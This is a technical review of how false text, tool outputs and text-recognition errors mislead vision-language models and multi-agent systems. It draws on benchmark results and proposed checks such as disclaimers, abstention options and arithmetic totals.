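GPT-5 rates the severity of a hallucination from 0 to 100, and the score weights this rating by how far the hallucination travels through the system. If the total distance is 10 and the severity is 60, a hallucination that travels a distance of 2 contributes about 3 points, one that travels 5 contributes 30, and one that travels 8 contributes about 57. The score therefore gives little weight to an error that the next agents drop and nearly full weight to one that passes through most of the system.

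ViF lowered this score by 34% to 40%, depending on how the agents were connected. The score was highest, and the reduction largest, in the "circular" arrangement, where a message from any agent can reach all the others. Of five methods designed to reduce hallucinations in a single model, the best lowered the score in that arrangement by just 5.4%, and one raised it by 18.4%. Yu and colleagues argue that these methods fail because the agents still exchange visual information only as text.

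Final answers improved much less than the snowballing score. Across eight benchmarks, ViF raised the average results of six models with about 7 billion parameters by 2.4% to 3.8%. In the circular arrangement, LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 91.0% to 93.3% on POPE. The benefit was greater in long exchanges. Without ViF, performance began to fall after about five turns and was worse than a single agent's by the twentieth, while with ViF it kept rising. ViF made the 7-billion-parameter model 8% to 13% slower.

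ViF requires training that also updates the language model, so some of the improvement may come from that training. But much of the gain seems to depend on the relay, because when the researchers removed three quarters of the relayed tokens, the POPE result fell from 93.3% to 91.7%, close to the original model's.

In one of their examples with ViF, the first agent listed a cat, a mirror and other objects at a sink, but reported that there was no toothbrush. The second agent, which had access to the image, noticed small pink and green objects shaped like brushes, and the third agreed that they were toothbrushes. The researchers do not show the same exchange without ViF, so the first agent's mistake might have been corrected anyway.

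Errors can grow or shrink as agents exchange text. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that hallucinations became less common at each step in a sequence of text-only agents, but factual accuracy and response quality also declined, perhaps because the agents removed true details along with false ones. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that hallucinations grew when text-only agents were densely connected or faced adversarial conditions. This growth resembles the results for ViF's circular arrangement.

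### A false search result followed by honest ones

An agent that can keep calling tools has another way to recover. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this with text-only agents on questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue. All later tool calls returned genuine results.

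The study covers 3,175 altered runs with three models and six kinds of alteration. In 87.5% of the runs the researchers judged, the agent still reached the right answer. In 54.8%, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures are shares of all judged runs, about 63% of the right answers came without that acknowledgement. Agents often noticed missing or clearly irrelevant evidence, but usually overlooked wrong evidence that was fluently written.

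The choice of model made the largest difference. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Both ranges are far above the video models' 39% accuracy after a false entity in the first step, but the two situations differ in several ways.

The most important difference is probably that the text agents' later tool calls returned unaltered results. A text agent that receives a false birthplace may later open another article that gives the true one. It can then answer correctly without noticing that the first result was wrong, which would explain why so many recoveries were silent. The video models received no new evidence after the planted error unless they looked back at the frames.

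The published figures do not separate recoveries that depended on later calls from those that did not. Suppose a later call supplied the missing fact in 80% of runs and the agent answered 98% of these correctly. To reach 87.5% overall, it would need to be right in only about 46% of the remaining runs. Two additional test conditions would separate the two kinds of recovery. In one, the agent would have to answer without further calls, and in the other, every later call would repeat the same falsehood.

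Memory may also have helped, since HotpotQA's answers are in Wikipedia and language models have probably read most of it during training. They cannot remember what was on a stranger's chair in a home video. But memory doesn't always protect a right answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's readiness to revise its beliefs lets external evidence correct weak ones, but can also let it overwrite strong and correct ones.

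Later tool calls are less useful to an agent working with images if they can fail in the same way as the first. The text study altered only one output, so the error never recurred. If a detector repeats its mistake on a second call, the second result appears to confirm the first.

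## What misleading text does to a model's confidence

SeeingEye and Active Visual-Context Refinement act only when the model is unsure, so they depend on false text lowering its confidence, which often doesn't happen.

### Two measures of confidence

In a multiple-choice question, the model assigns each option letter a probability. Answer entropy measures how widely these probabilities are spread:

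answer entropy = −(sum over all options of *p* × ln *p*)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. With four options, it is at most ln 4, or about 1.39. The table shows four possible states of a model when the right answer is A.

| State of the model | A | B | C | D | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Torn between A and B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
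| No idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Sure and wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Entropy does not depend on which option is right, so it is the same whether a confident model is right or wrong. A false caption for B that shifts the model halfway to B raises the entropy from 0.17 to 0.79, but one that shifts it fully to B returns the entropy to 0.17. The error then shows only in the probability of the right option, which falls from 0.97 to 0.01.

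### False captions and false openings

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked both measures in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They tested five open models that other groups built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. The questions came from five benchmarks and covered counting, distance and the positions of objects. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer and stated it either in a caption before the question or in the opening sentences of the model's reasoning.

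False captions and false openings both lowered accuracy substantially. The caption "This is an image." left accuracy almost unchanged, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. Correct captions and openings raised accuracy.

In a related test, the models had to draw a box around an object described in words. If the object was on the right, the caption mentioned an object on the left, or the opening told the model to focus on an object there. The table shows how much of the original overlap between the model's box and the correct box was lost.

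| Model | Loss after the caption | Loss after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

The caption in this test need not even be false, since a photograph can have objects on both sides. Yet it halved Video-R1's overlap.

On the multiple-choice questions, both kinds of false text reduced the probability of the right letter and raised entropy somewhat. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 reacted most strongly to false openings. Their probability for the right letter fell close to zero while their entropy changed only moderately, which Zhao and colleagues describe as close to "confidently misled". SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial kept a relatively high probability on the right letter, but when SpaceR drew boxes, the false opening reduced its overlap by 80%.

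### How written reasoning makes an answer look certain

Vision-R1 was almost always confident, even without misleading text. On 3DSRBench, a set of questions about spatial relations, it answered 54.2% of questions correctly, with an average entropy of 0.000024 across its whole vocabulary, not just the option letters. Even if all of that entropy came from the wrong answers, it would typically have given those answers probabilities above 99.99%.

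Much of this certainty comes from the written reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues made Vision-R1 skip its reasoning, its entropy rose to 0.10 and its accuracy hardly changed, at 53.7%. Skipping the reasoning raised Video-R1's entropy from 0.26 to 3.05, while its accuracy went from 56.6% to 56.8%. A model's reasoning has usually named an answer before the model gives its final one, so only that answer fits the text. Entropy at that point reflects how settled the reasoning is, which may have little to do with how clearly the model perceived the image. If the reasoning builds on a false statement, the model can be as certain of a wrong answer as of a right one.

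Reinforcement learning probably adds to this. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, its answer entropy fell steadily, including on questions with false captions.

They also tested whether a model's confidence without misleading text predicts which of its answers will survive that text. For false captions, entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.71, against 0.50 for guessing. The probability of the right letter did better, at 0.64 to 0.73, but a working system can't use it because the right letter isn't known in advance.

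### Disclaimers and the option "I'm not sure"

Adding a disclaimer such as "But I might be wrong" to a false caption, or "But I think" to a false opening, recovered some of the lost accuracy. The probability of the right letter often returned almost to its original level, most noticeably for VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, so the false text had not erased what these models could perceive.

The same additions lowered accuracy when the caption or opening was correct. A disclaimer therefore makes the model discount the text whether or not it is true. "But I think" goes further than a warning, because the model has to continue with something that contrasts with the earlier text. Attaching a disclaimer to every tool output would probably raise accuracy when the tool is wrong and lower it when the tool is right.

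Zhao and colleagues also added the option "I'm not sure" and told the models to choose it when unsure. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

| Text added to the question | Chose "I'm not sure" | Change in accuracy from offering the option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | −0.4 points |
| False caption | 6.1% | −1.7 points |
| False opening | 4.0% | −2.1 points |

Accuracy tended to fall when models could answer "I'm not sure", because that reply is always scored as an error, even when it replaces a right answer. The option could still be worthwhile in practice. With a false caption, fewer than three in ten of these replies replaced a right answer, assuming nothing else changed, and the rest replaced wrong ones.

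After a false opening, SpaceR chose "I'm not sure" on 3.4% of questions, but its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, so the new option or the instruction must also have changed some of its other answers. The researchers conclude that the models were misled rather than merely unsure. The strongest evidence for this is that false openings lowered accuracy without making the models choose "I'm not sure" more often.

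### Closed models

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than the open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. Adding a disclaimer often restored their accuracy almost to its original level. The researchers could not insert text directly into these models' reasoning, so they firmly instructed the models to continue from the false opening. A model that did so may just have been following the instruction. The entropy results cover only the open models.

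The closed models often detected that a caption contradicted the image, but they were inconsistent about which to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a caption that claimed there were two cats, because it identified one of them as a reflection. In another case, the model correctly counted four bananas, but the caption said there were none. It misinterpreted the request as a logic puzzle with the caption as its premise, and answered zero.

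### A consistent explanation can still be false

A model's confidence concerns only its answer, not whether the answer agrees with its reasoning or whether that reasoning describes the image correctly. Four examples from Zhao and colleagues show how a response can have one of these properties without the others.

| Example | Right answer? | Answer agrees with reasoning? | Description matches image? |
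|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker ignores a false caption and correctly finds that a boat is lower than a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceR repeats a false opening that places some apples at the top, then answers "bottom right" | Yes | No | No |
| A model the researchers trained copies a caption that calls carrot sticks celery, then answers "celery" | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro counts four bananas, then answers zero because of the caption | No | Yes | Yes |

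Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the answer agrees with the reasoning. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, judge this, and it matched the majority view of three human annotators on 91.8% of 600 examples. After a false caption, the answer was right but did not agree with the reasoning in about 10% to 15% of all outputs. For example, SpaceR's answer about the apples was right because it did not follow from the reasoning. The models that resisted false text best also had the most disagreement of this kind.

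Rewarding a model for answers that agree with its reasoning does not solve the problem. The researchers trained the model that answered "celery" on a mix of true and false text, and rewarded it only when its answer was right and agreed with its reasoning. Copying a true caption was an easy way to get that reward, and the model began to copy false captions too.

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses a second vision-language model as a judge to check whether a model's reasoning matches the image. The judge first describes the image and splits the reasoning into steps. It labels each step as perception, such as "there is a dog on the left", or as reasoning, such as "so there are three animals". It then checks only the perception steps against the image, because a pure inference is not a direct claim about what is visible.

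The researchers found only a weak link between right answers and correct perception steps. One explanation is that a model can answer from its internal processing of the image, or from general expectations, and produce reasoning that played no part in the decision. A right answer therefore doesn't show that a caption or detection in the reasoning was correct.

The judge also makes mistakes. On 300 examples, the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, correlated with human annotators at 0.93 on which steps were perception steps, but only at 0.69 on whether those steps were correct. Errors in its own description of the image could also affect its verdicts. When a step fails the check, Uppaal and colleagues' method has the model rewrite that step and continue from there. This reduced false perception steps without lowering accuracy.

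### Why the text so often prevails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, argue that a model's choice between text and image depends on how uncertain it is about each. They made simple pictures of coloured shapes and paired them with text that gave a different colour. To make the image harder, they shrank or partly hid the shape. To make the text harder, they replaced a direct statement with a clue, such as that the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured the model's answer entropy with each source alone and combined the two:

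relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − image entropy) ÷ (text entropy + image entropy)

The result runs from −2, when the text is far easier for the model, to +2, when the image is far easier. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as it rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value at which they followed each source equally often. The Qwen models followed the image unless the text was clearly easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or favoured the text.

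A tool output is usually a plain statement, so it falls at the easy end of this scale. Suppose a model is 99% sure of an answer from the image alone (an entropy of about 0.056) and 99.99% sure of a different answer from the text alone (about 0.001). The relative uncertainty is −1.93, close to the minimum, even though the model was nearly certain of its answer from the image. This may help explain why near-certainty protects models so little. Lyu and colleagues found that models that had answered a question about a photograph with a probability above 0.99 recovered from a false statement in their reasoning only 47.5% of the time.

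Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, show how such a conflict can end in a confident answer. They blurred images and replaced words in conflicting texts at random, then tested whether a simple rule could predict a model's preference:

log-odds of the text's answer = *a* × text evidence + *b* × image evidence + prior log-odds

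The evidence from each source is how much it shifts the model's log-odds when presented alone, with negative values favouring the image's answer. The weights *a* and *b* are fitted to each model and dataset. On combinations of blur and noise not used to fit it, the rule accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in a fourth. A rule in which the model follows the more confident source accounted for 45% to 61%.

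Suppose a model has no prior preference between two answers, and the text supports one by 1,000 to 1 while the image supports the other by 50 to 1. If the model weights the text and image equally, the odds are 20 to 1 for the text's answer, a probability of 95%. If it gives the image one and a half times the weight of the text, the text's answer still has a probability of 74%. A model can therefore give images more weight and still follow the text, because the text is more explicit.

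The evidence in this rule measures how much a text influences the model, which can differ greatly from how reliable the text's source is. The models followed a passage less when it contained random words, which are a visible sign that something is wrong, but a false caption from a good captioner is fluent and has no such sign.

### What happens inside the model

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* traces conflicts between text and image through a model's layers, the successive stages of processing between input and answer. It introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset in which a statement contradicts the image. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. LLaVA's answer stabilized in its middle layers, while Qwen's preferred answer changed abruptly in its late ones.

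To test whether MLPs, processing blocks found in each layer, cause the models to follow the text, the researchers replaced those around the point where each model commits to an answer. This reversed 73.3% of the answers in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The MLPs therefore play a causal role, though much less of LLaVA's behaviour depends on the ones in that region. Further tests indicated that the MLPs bias the model towards expectations from language only when conflicting text has activated them. The researchers could also push either model towards the image or the text, without retraining, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity.

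*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that in many failures where text contradicts the image, the middle layers gave a higher probability to the correct answer from the image, but deeper layers replaced it with the text's answer. A method that detects this reversal and restores the earlier prediction improved results on conflict benchmarks by up to 9.4%. In these failures, the model's confidence in its final answer gives no sign that a different answer was more probable a few layers earlier.

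*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models retained visual evidence even in their last layer but did not use it. The models scored close to zero on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. A decoder trained only on ordinary photographs then redrew each picture from the models' final-layer image data, and human annotators found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures.

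Li and colleagues compared altured images with sentences stating the same unusual facts. Across six models, an instruction to rely on the evidence worked 73.9% of the time when the evidence was a sentence and 45.7% when it was an image. An instruction to ignore the evidence worked 69.5% of the time for sentences and 68.9% for images. They conclude that models encode this kind of visual evidence but cannot reliably control how much they rely on it. The comparison favours text because the sentence states the fact outright, while the image may require counting or inference. But a caption or detector report has the same advantage over an image, since it also states its claims outright.

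These findings concern conspicuous features such as colour and number. They do not show that a model has encoded a tiny statue or a blurred digit, which it may have failed to perceive. Li and colleagues also studied conflicts between the evidence and the model's general knowledge, not between text and an image.

### From captions to tool outputs

Most of these experiments used captions, written statements or sentences in the model's own reasoning. The most direct evidence that tool outputs have the same effect comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured a collapse in the model's belief after a false detector report. The relative-uncertainty explanation should also apply to tool outputs, because they usually make plain claims, while the image becomes more uncertain when the object is small or blurred.

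The size of the effect is much harder to generalize from captions to tool outputs. Gemini's mistake about the bananas depended on treating the caption as a premise set by the user, and a model has less reason to read a message labelled as a detector's output that way. But a model may treat a tool's output as more reliable than an anonymous caption.

Language models do not always accept a tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases of language models solving mathematical problems with tools. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and a tool's result, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. However, these conflicts were between two pieces of text, not between text and an image.

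Training runs by Zhao and colleagues are another sign that a false tool output could become harder to reject once an agent has restated it in its own reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with both true and false text, it became much better at resisting false captions but improved less against false openings to its reasoning. They suggest that a model treats a caption as extra information it can set aside, but is strongly conditioned to continue reasoning that has already begun.

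## A misread number: errors from text recognition

A misread number can look just as plausible in the context as the right one. In a run described in *AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had to answer a question about a rotated image. It tried repeatedly to turn the image upright and failed, then read "831K" as "83K" and gave a wrong answer.

If K stands for thousands, misreading 831K as 83K removed 748,000, or 90% of the value. Losing either of the other digits would have been slightly worse, leaving 81K or 31K. If the question had asked for this figure's share of a 1,662K total, the error would have changed the answer from 50% to 5%.

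A misspelt word usually does less harm than a misread number, because most strings of letters are not words. Someone who reads "recieved" can tell that it is wrong and what it should be. But every string of digits is a number, so a reader can't tell from "83K" alone that a digit is missing.

When a text-recognition model substitutes a digit instead of dropping one, the size of the error depends on the digit's position. In an example from *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark of financial documents, a model read 21,429,000 as 21,829,000, an error of 1.9%. Raising the first digit by four instead would have almost tripled the figure.

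Average accuracy hides such errors. One lost digit on a page of 2,000 characters is an error rate of 0.05%. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.17 between models' accuracy in transcribing text and their accuracy in answering questions about it. Most transcription errors probably do not affect the detail that determines the answer, though the study could not rule out effects from errors in single critical words or numbers. Some evaluations therefore weight errors by importance. The invoice test in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a wrong number or date a penalty of 3 and a misspelling a penalty of 1.

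### Where GPT-5's errors came from

AdaptMMBench has 1,420 questions about photographs, charts and documents, computer screens, science and mathematics. For some questions, Zhang and colleagues rotated the image or changed its brightness or contrast. GPT-5 could decide whether to crop, rotate or enhance an image. It answered 78.7% of the main 1,300 questions correctly, and the researchers sorted its errors by cause.

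| What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The model enlarged the wrong region or transformed the image wrongly | 42.3% |
| It handled the image correctly but still answered wrongly | 7.3% |
| It used tools on a question it could answer without them | 8.3% |
| It used no tools, and forcing it to use them corrected the answer | 7.0% |
| It used no tools, and forcing it to use them did not help | 6.3% |
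| The question was beyond the model's ability | 28.8% |

The error that lost a digit falls into the largest category. So does a run in which GPT-5 had to read question 238 in a dense document but enlarged question 235 and reasoned correctly about the wrong text. The category shares cover all five subject areas, so they do not measure how often the model misreads text.

The 7.3% amounts to about 20 answers. In the printed example, GPT-5 enhanced the image and correctly counted two objects, then overcautiously rejected its own count. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the images and text accumulated in the context, because the model solved the same questions when given the right view directly. Some of these answers may have changed by chance. *Is Cognition Consistent with Perception?* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict in documents, where a model's answer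 can contradict the text the model itself recognised on the page.

### Replacing what is printed with what is likely

Classical OCR programs such as Tesseract identify characters largely from their shapes. A vision-language model generates a transcript word by word, and each word depends on the image, the text so far and what the model learned about language. When the printed text is unusual, the model may therefore write more likely text instead. *VisualOverload* (2025) reports that models read "accidunt" as "accident".

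Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured this tendency with 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters but printed every character legibly. In some versions they scrambled the inner letters of words ("standard" became "sdanartd"). In others they substituted similar-looking letters or replaced words with random letters. They then asked 15 systems to extract the text.

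The table gives results for scrambled English words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words on the page.

| System | Type | Rise in word error rate | Misread words restored to normal spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Classical OCR | 0.17 points | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General vision-language model | 0.13 points | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General vision-language model | 1.94 points | 24.0% |
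| Qwen3-VL-4B | General vision-language model | 3.31 points | 31.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 6.90 points | 46.4% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Vision-language model for OCR | 1.40 points | 53.7% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language model for OCR | 3.42 points | 58.6% |

Lee and colleagues describe the last column as a share of all scrambled words, but it must be a share of the scrambled words each system misread. They scrambled about 7.3% of the words. If LightOnOCR had restored 53.7% of those, its word error rate would have risen by about 3.9 points, but it rose by 1.4.

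Gemini-3-Flash shows that a vision-language model can read text without rewriting it, but size alone may not be enough to prevent rewriting. In an earlier version of the study, Lee, Mohta and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-235B misread fewer altered words than the 4-billion-parameter model. But when it misread a word altered with look-alike letters in a scientific paper, it gave the original word 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the smaller model.

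To study Qwen3-VL-4B's internal processing, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked the model to read it. The model restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words, 6.0% of words with look-alike letters and no random strings. It restored up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters but none with eight or more. In one early layer, it gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the normal spelling. They conclude that the model detects the change but its output does not reflect it, mainly when its internal representation of the altered word stays close to that of the original.

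They also report that errors spread to unaltered words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, scrambling raised the error rate on those words from 0.40% to 2.93%. This may be an overestimate, because the full-page count may have assigned some errors on scrambled words to neighbouring words. The model misread only 3.95% of the scrambled words by that count, but failed to copy 30.8% of them exactly in the one-word test.

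These experiments altered words rather than numbers. An arbitrary invoice number is more like a random string than a misspelt word, so a model may have no familiar version to restore. Years, round prices and standard doses follow more familiar patterns, so a model is probably more likely to misread them by substituting a familiar value.

The same pattern appears in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered characters in editions in both languages, and the output of all five vision-language models they tested moved further from the printed text than that of two classical text-recognition systems. On real scans, the models also made errors that the classical systems did not, such as repeating text endlessly and writing in the wrong script.

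Classical OCR performs poorly on bad scans, so it is not better overall. In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) used Claude models to read and digitise old election returns. On three very poor pages from 1888, their system reproduced 99.7% of the digits, compared with 67.4% for Tesseract.

### "MMOTEL" and "PULLa"

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), Shu, Lin and colleagues studied the same tendency in photographs. They edited signs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa", but models still reported the original words.

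They then built a test of 1,740 examples from public photo collections, choosing text that a model can't easily guess, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Some questions ask the model to list the visible text, and others offer several options, including similar-looking strings. GPT-4o's F1 score was 45.3, compared with 96.8 for people. The gap does not measure rewriting alone, because the researchers also favoured text that was partly hidden, low in contrast or in an unusual font.

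Layers that attended more to the text in the image were less likely to favour the wrong word. Shu and colleagues used this to design a correction that needs no training. It estimates where the text is, finds the layer that attends to it most, and mixes a tenth of that layer's output into the final layer. The correction raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8 and Mini-Monkey's from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text poorly, gained only 0.6 points.

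*When Semantics Mislead Vision* reports that asking models to look again barely helped them read strings where the likely word is wrong. The researchers showed each model its first answer and asked it to examine the text carefully and correct any mistake. Mini-Monkey's score rose by 0.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by 0.2, although the second pass more than doubled the running time. The request helped Mini-Monkey more on ordinary questions about text in photographs, raising its score by 1.5 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on another.

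### Admitting that a digit is unreadable

A clear "MMOTEL" gives a model enough evidence to read it correctly. When a blot covers a digit, the model lacks that evidence and should say so. He, Zhang and colleagues built the KIE-HVQA dataset to test this in *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), with 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. They blurred or covered characters in the answers. Two vision-language models judged whether each damaged character was still visible, and people decided when the models disagreed.

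The model has to treat each character in one of three ways:

- If the character is clear, the model copies it.
- If it is damaged but a person could still recognise it, the model copies it and marks it as partly hidden.
- If nobody could recognise it, the model leaves a gap.

In one example, the question is how much carbohydrate a food contains per 100 grams, and the second digit of the amount is hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 54.1 g. After training, it wrote "5", then a marker for a hidden character, then ".1g". That answer is less convenient but honest, since the hidden digit could be anything from 0 to 9.

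He and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples that included reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the ones with above-average rewards. The reward rests on three comparisons with the correct response:

reward = c₁ × score for unclear characters + c₂ × score for clear characters + c₃ × score for the final reading

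Each score is 1 minus the error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text divided by the length of the longer text. The constants set the weights, and the full method also lowers the reward when there are counting errors.

In the carbohydrate example, scoring only the final reading penalises a guess too little. If the correct response is "5 .1g", with a space for the hidden digit, the guess "54.1g" needs one edit in five characters and still scores 0.8. The separate score for unclear characters penalises the guess more directly. In *Seeing is Believing?*, the version trained only on the final reading scored 54.06 on unclear characters, compared with 61.34 for the version trained on all three scores.

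| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after worked examples | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

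Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The trained model also kept its ordinary reading ability, scoring within two points of the original model on three standard tests.

But the gap between the trained model and GPT-4o probably overstates the difference in honesty. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on perfectly clear characters, although it reads ordinary documents well. Much of its loss must come from its unfamiliarity with sorting and marking characters, which the other model had been trained to do. The baseline is also uncertain, because the published results for the small Qwen model and the 72-billion-parameter one are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

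### Correcting the image and reading again

The failure with "831K" began with the image's orientation, so an obvious check is to turn the page upright before reading it. Results from AdaptMMBench, which includes 60 questions about charts and documents with distorted images, give some idea of the possible gain. GPT-5 answered 60.0% of these questions correctly without tools, 75.0% when it could correct the image itself, and 88.3% when the researchers also supplied a corrected version. Gemini-3-Pro scored 85.0%, 90.0% and 95.0%. (These figures follow from the main results. The appendix prints them under "Knowledge", apparently because its column headings are in the wrong order.) The distortions also include darkness and low contrast, so the gain is not due to orientation alone.

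Page orientation can greatly affect how accurately tables are read. In a volume of election returns, Zhou and Snyder found that Amazon Textract, a commercial text-recognition tool, read 54 of the 58 pages of one kind sideways. On three of the volume's pages, it reproduced 76.7% of the digits but put only one of 1,494 figures in the right cell. Zhou and Snyder specify the orientation in advance. *Seeing Straight* (2025) detects it with a separate classifier. This is more practical for mixed documents, but the classifier is another tool that can be wrong.

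Reading again at higher resolution helps only if the original image contains more detail than the model received the first time. In some of Zhou and Snyder's scans, a digit is about nine pixels tall. They warn that enlarging such a digit adds no information and can introduce false shapes, so they first read every cell at its original size. They enlarge a cell when two readings disagree or a reading looks suspicious, and they leave it blank if it is still illegible.

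### Why two readers can agree on the same error

Comparing two readings catches an error only when the readings differ:

P(error goes unnoticed) = P(first reader is wrong) × P(second reader gives the same wrong answer, given that the first is wrong)

Suppose two readers each misread 1% of numbers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01% of numbers, and their wrong readings will often differ. If the second reader repeats 60% of the first one's errors, they will agree on a wrong reading for 0.6% of numbers, at least 60 times as often as with independent errors.

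Vision-language models can share errors because they were trained on similar text. If two models are both biased toward reading "MOTEL", both will drop the extra M, and their agreement will look like evidence that the reading is correct. Running the same model twice can also repeat an error. Zhou and Snyder have Claude models read each column twice, with each reading done without access to the other, but they note that the errors in the two readings are still not independent.

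Tesseract, a classical OCR program, never restored a scrambled word in Lee and colleagues' test, which suggests that such a program would be a better partner in this respect, though the test measured each system separately. The two would often disagree on poor scans, where the classical program makes many mistakes, and a disagreement doesn't show which reading is right. Zhou and Snyder use the text already embedded in some scanned files as an extra reading. It differed from the models' readings in 167 of 2,815 cells, which people then inspected, but they never used it to decide a value because it also contained misread digits and shifted rows.

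Readers that don't share a language bias can still make the same error when the print is misleading. In a Minnesota table from 1889–90, a broken 42 looks like 12, and both a human typist and the machine read it as 12. The number had to be 42 for the column to add up to its printed total.

*Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) rechecks characters that look alike, such as S and 5 or B and 8. This method could address 169 of 314 OCR errors (53.8%), but it can't restore a missing character, so it would not have recovered the 1 in "831K".

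### Checking numbers against a printed total

A printed total can expose a misread number even when every reader makes the same error, because the total can be checked against the other numbers on the page. Suppose a column lists 831, 240 and 129, with a printed total of 1,200. If a reader drops the 1 and reads 831 as 83, the column adds up to 452, which is 748 too low.

The size of the gap can also suggest the cause. A single substituted digit leaves a gap with only one nonzero digit, such as 30 for the broken 42 or 400,000 for the misread financial figure. Two swapped digits leave a gap divisible by nine. These are clues about where to look, but the correct value still has to come from the page.

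Zhou and Snyder tested this check on 2,201 columns of Wisconsin election results. It accepted 2,042 columns whose figures added up exactly. In another 118, two readers had confirmed every figure but the printed arithmetic was wrong, so the system released them with a flag. It withheld the remaining 41. Official county returns confirmed 933 of the 934 accepted sums that the researchers could test.

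Those returns confirm the sums but not every figure in the columns. If a reader swaps two figures within a column, the total stays the same. Two errors can also cancel out, which is more likely in long columns. A column can also add up correctly but appear under the wrong candidate's name.

The check is reliable only when the readings are already nearly right. On the three poor pages from 1888, 51 columns from Zhou and Snyder's own reader passed the check, and all were correct. When they applied it to the output of four open-source OCR programs, 23 columns passed across all the settings they tried, and every one was wrong. Consistency tests for charts also miss errors. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), 28 of 97 errors of one type went undetected by all of the tests.

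If a column's total is used to fill in an unreadable number, it can no longer reveal errors in the other figures. In a table from Polk County, Iowa, the other 75 figures in a column added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so the missing figure seemed to be 267. Zhou and Snyder left it blank. If the reader had also misread another figure as 30 too low, the calculated value would have been 297, and the column would have contained two errors but still added up. An agent that adjusts digits to match a total loses the check in the same way.

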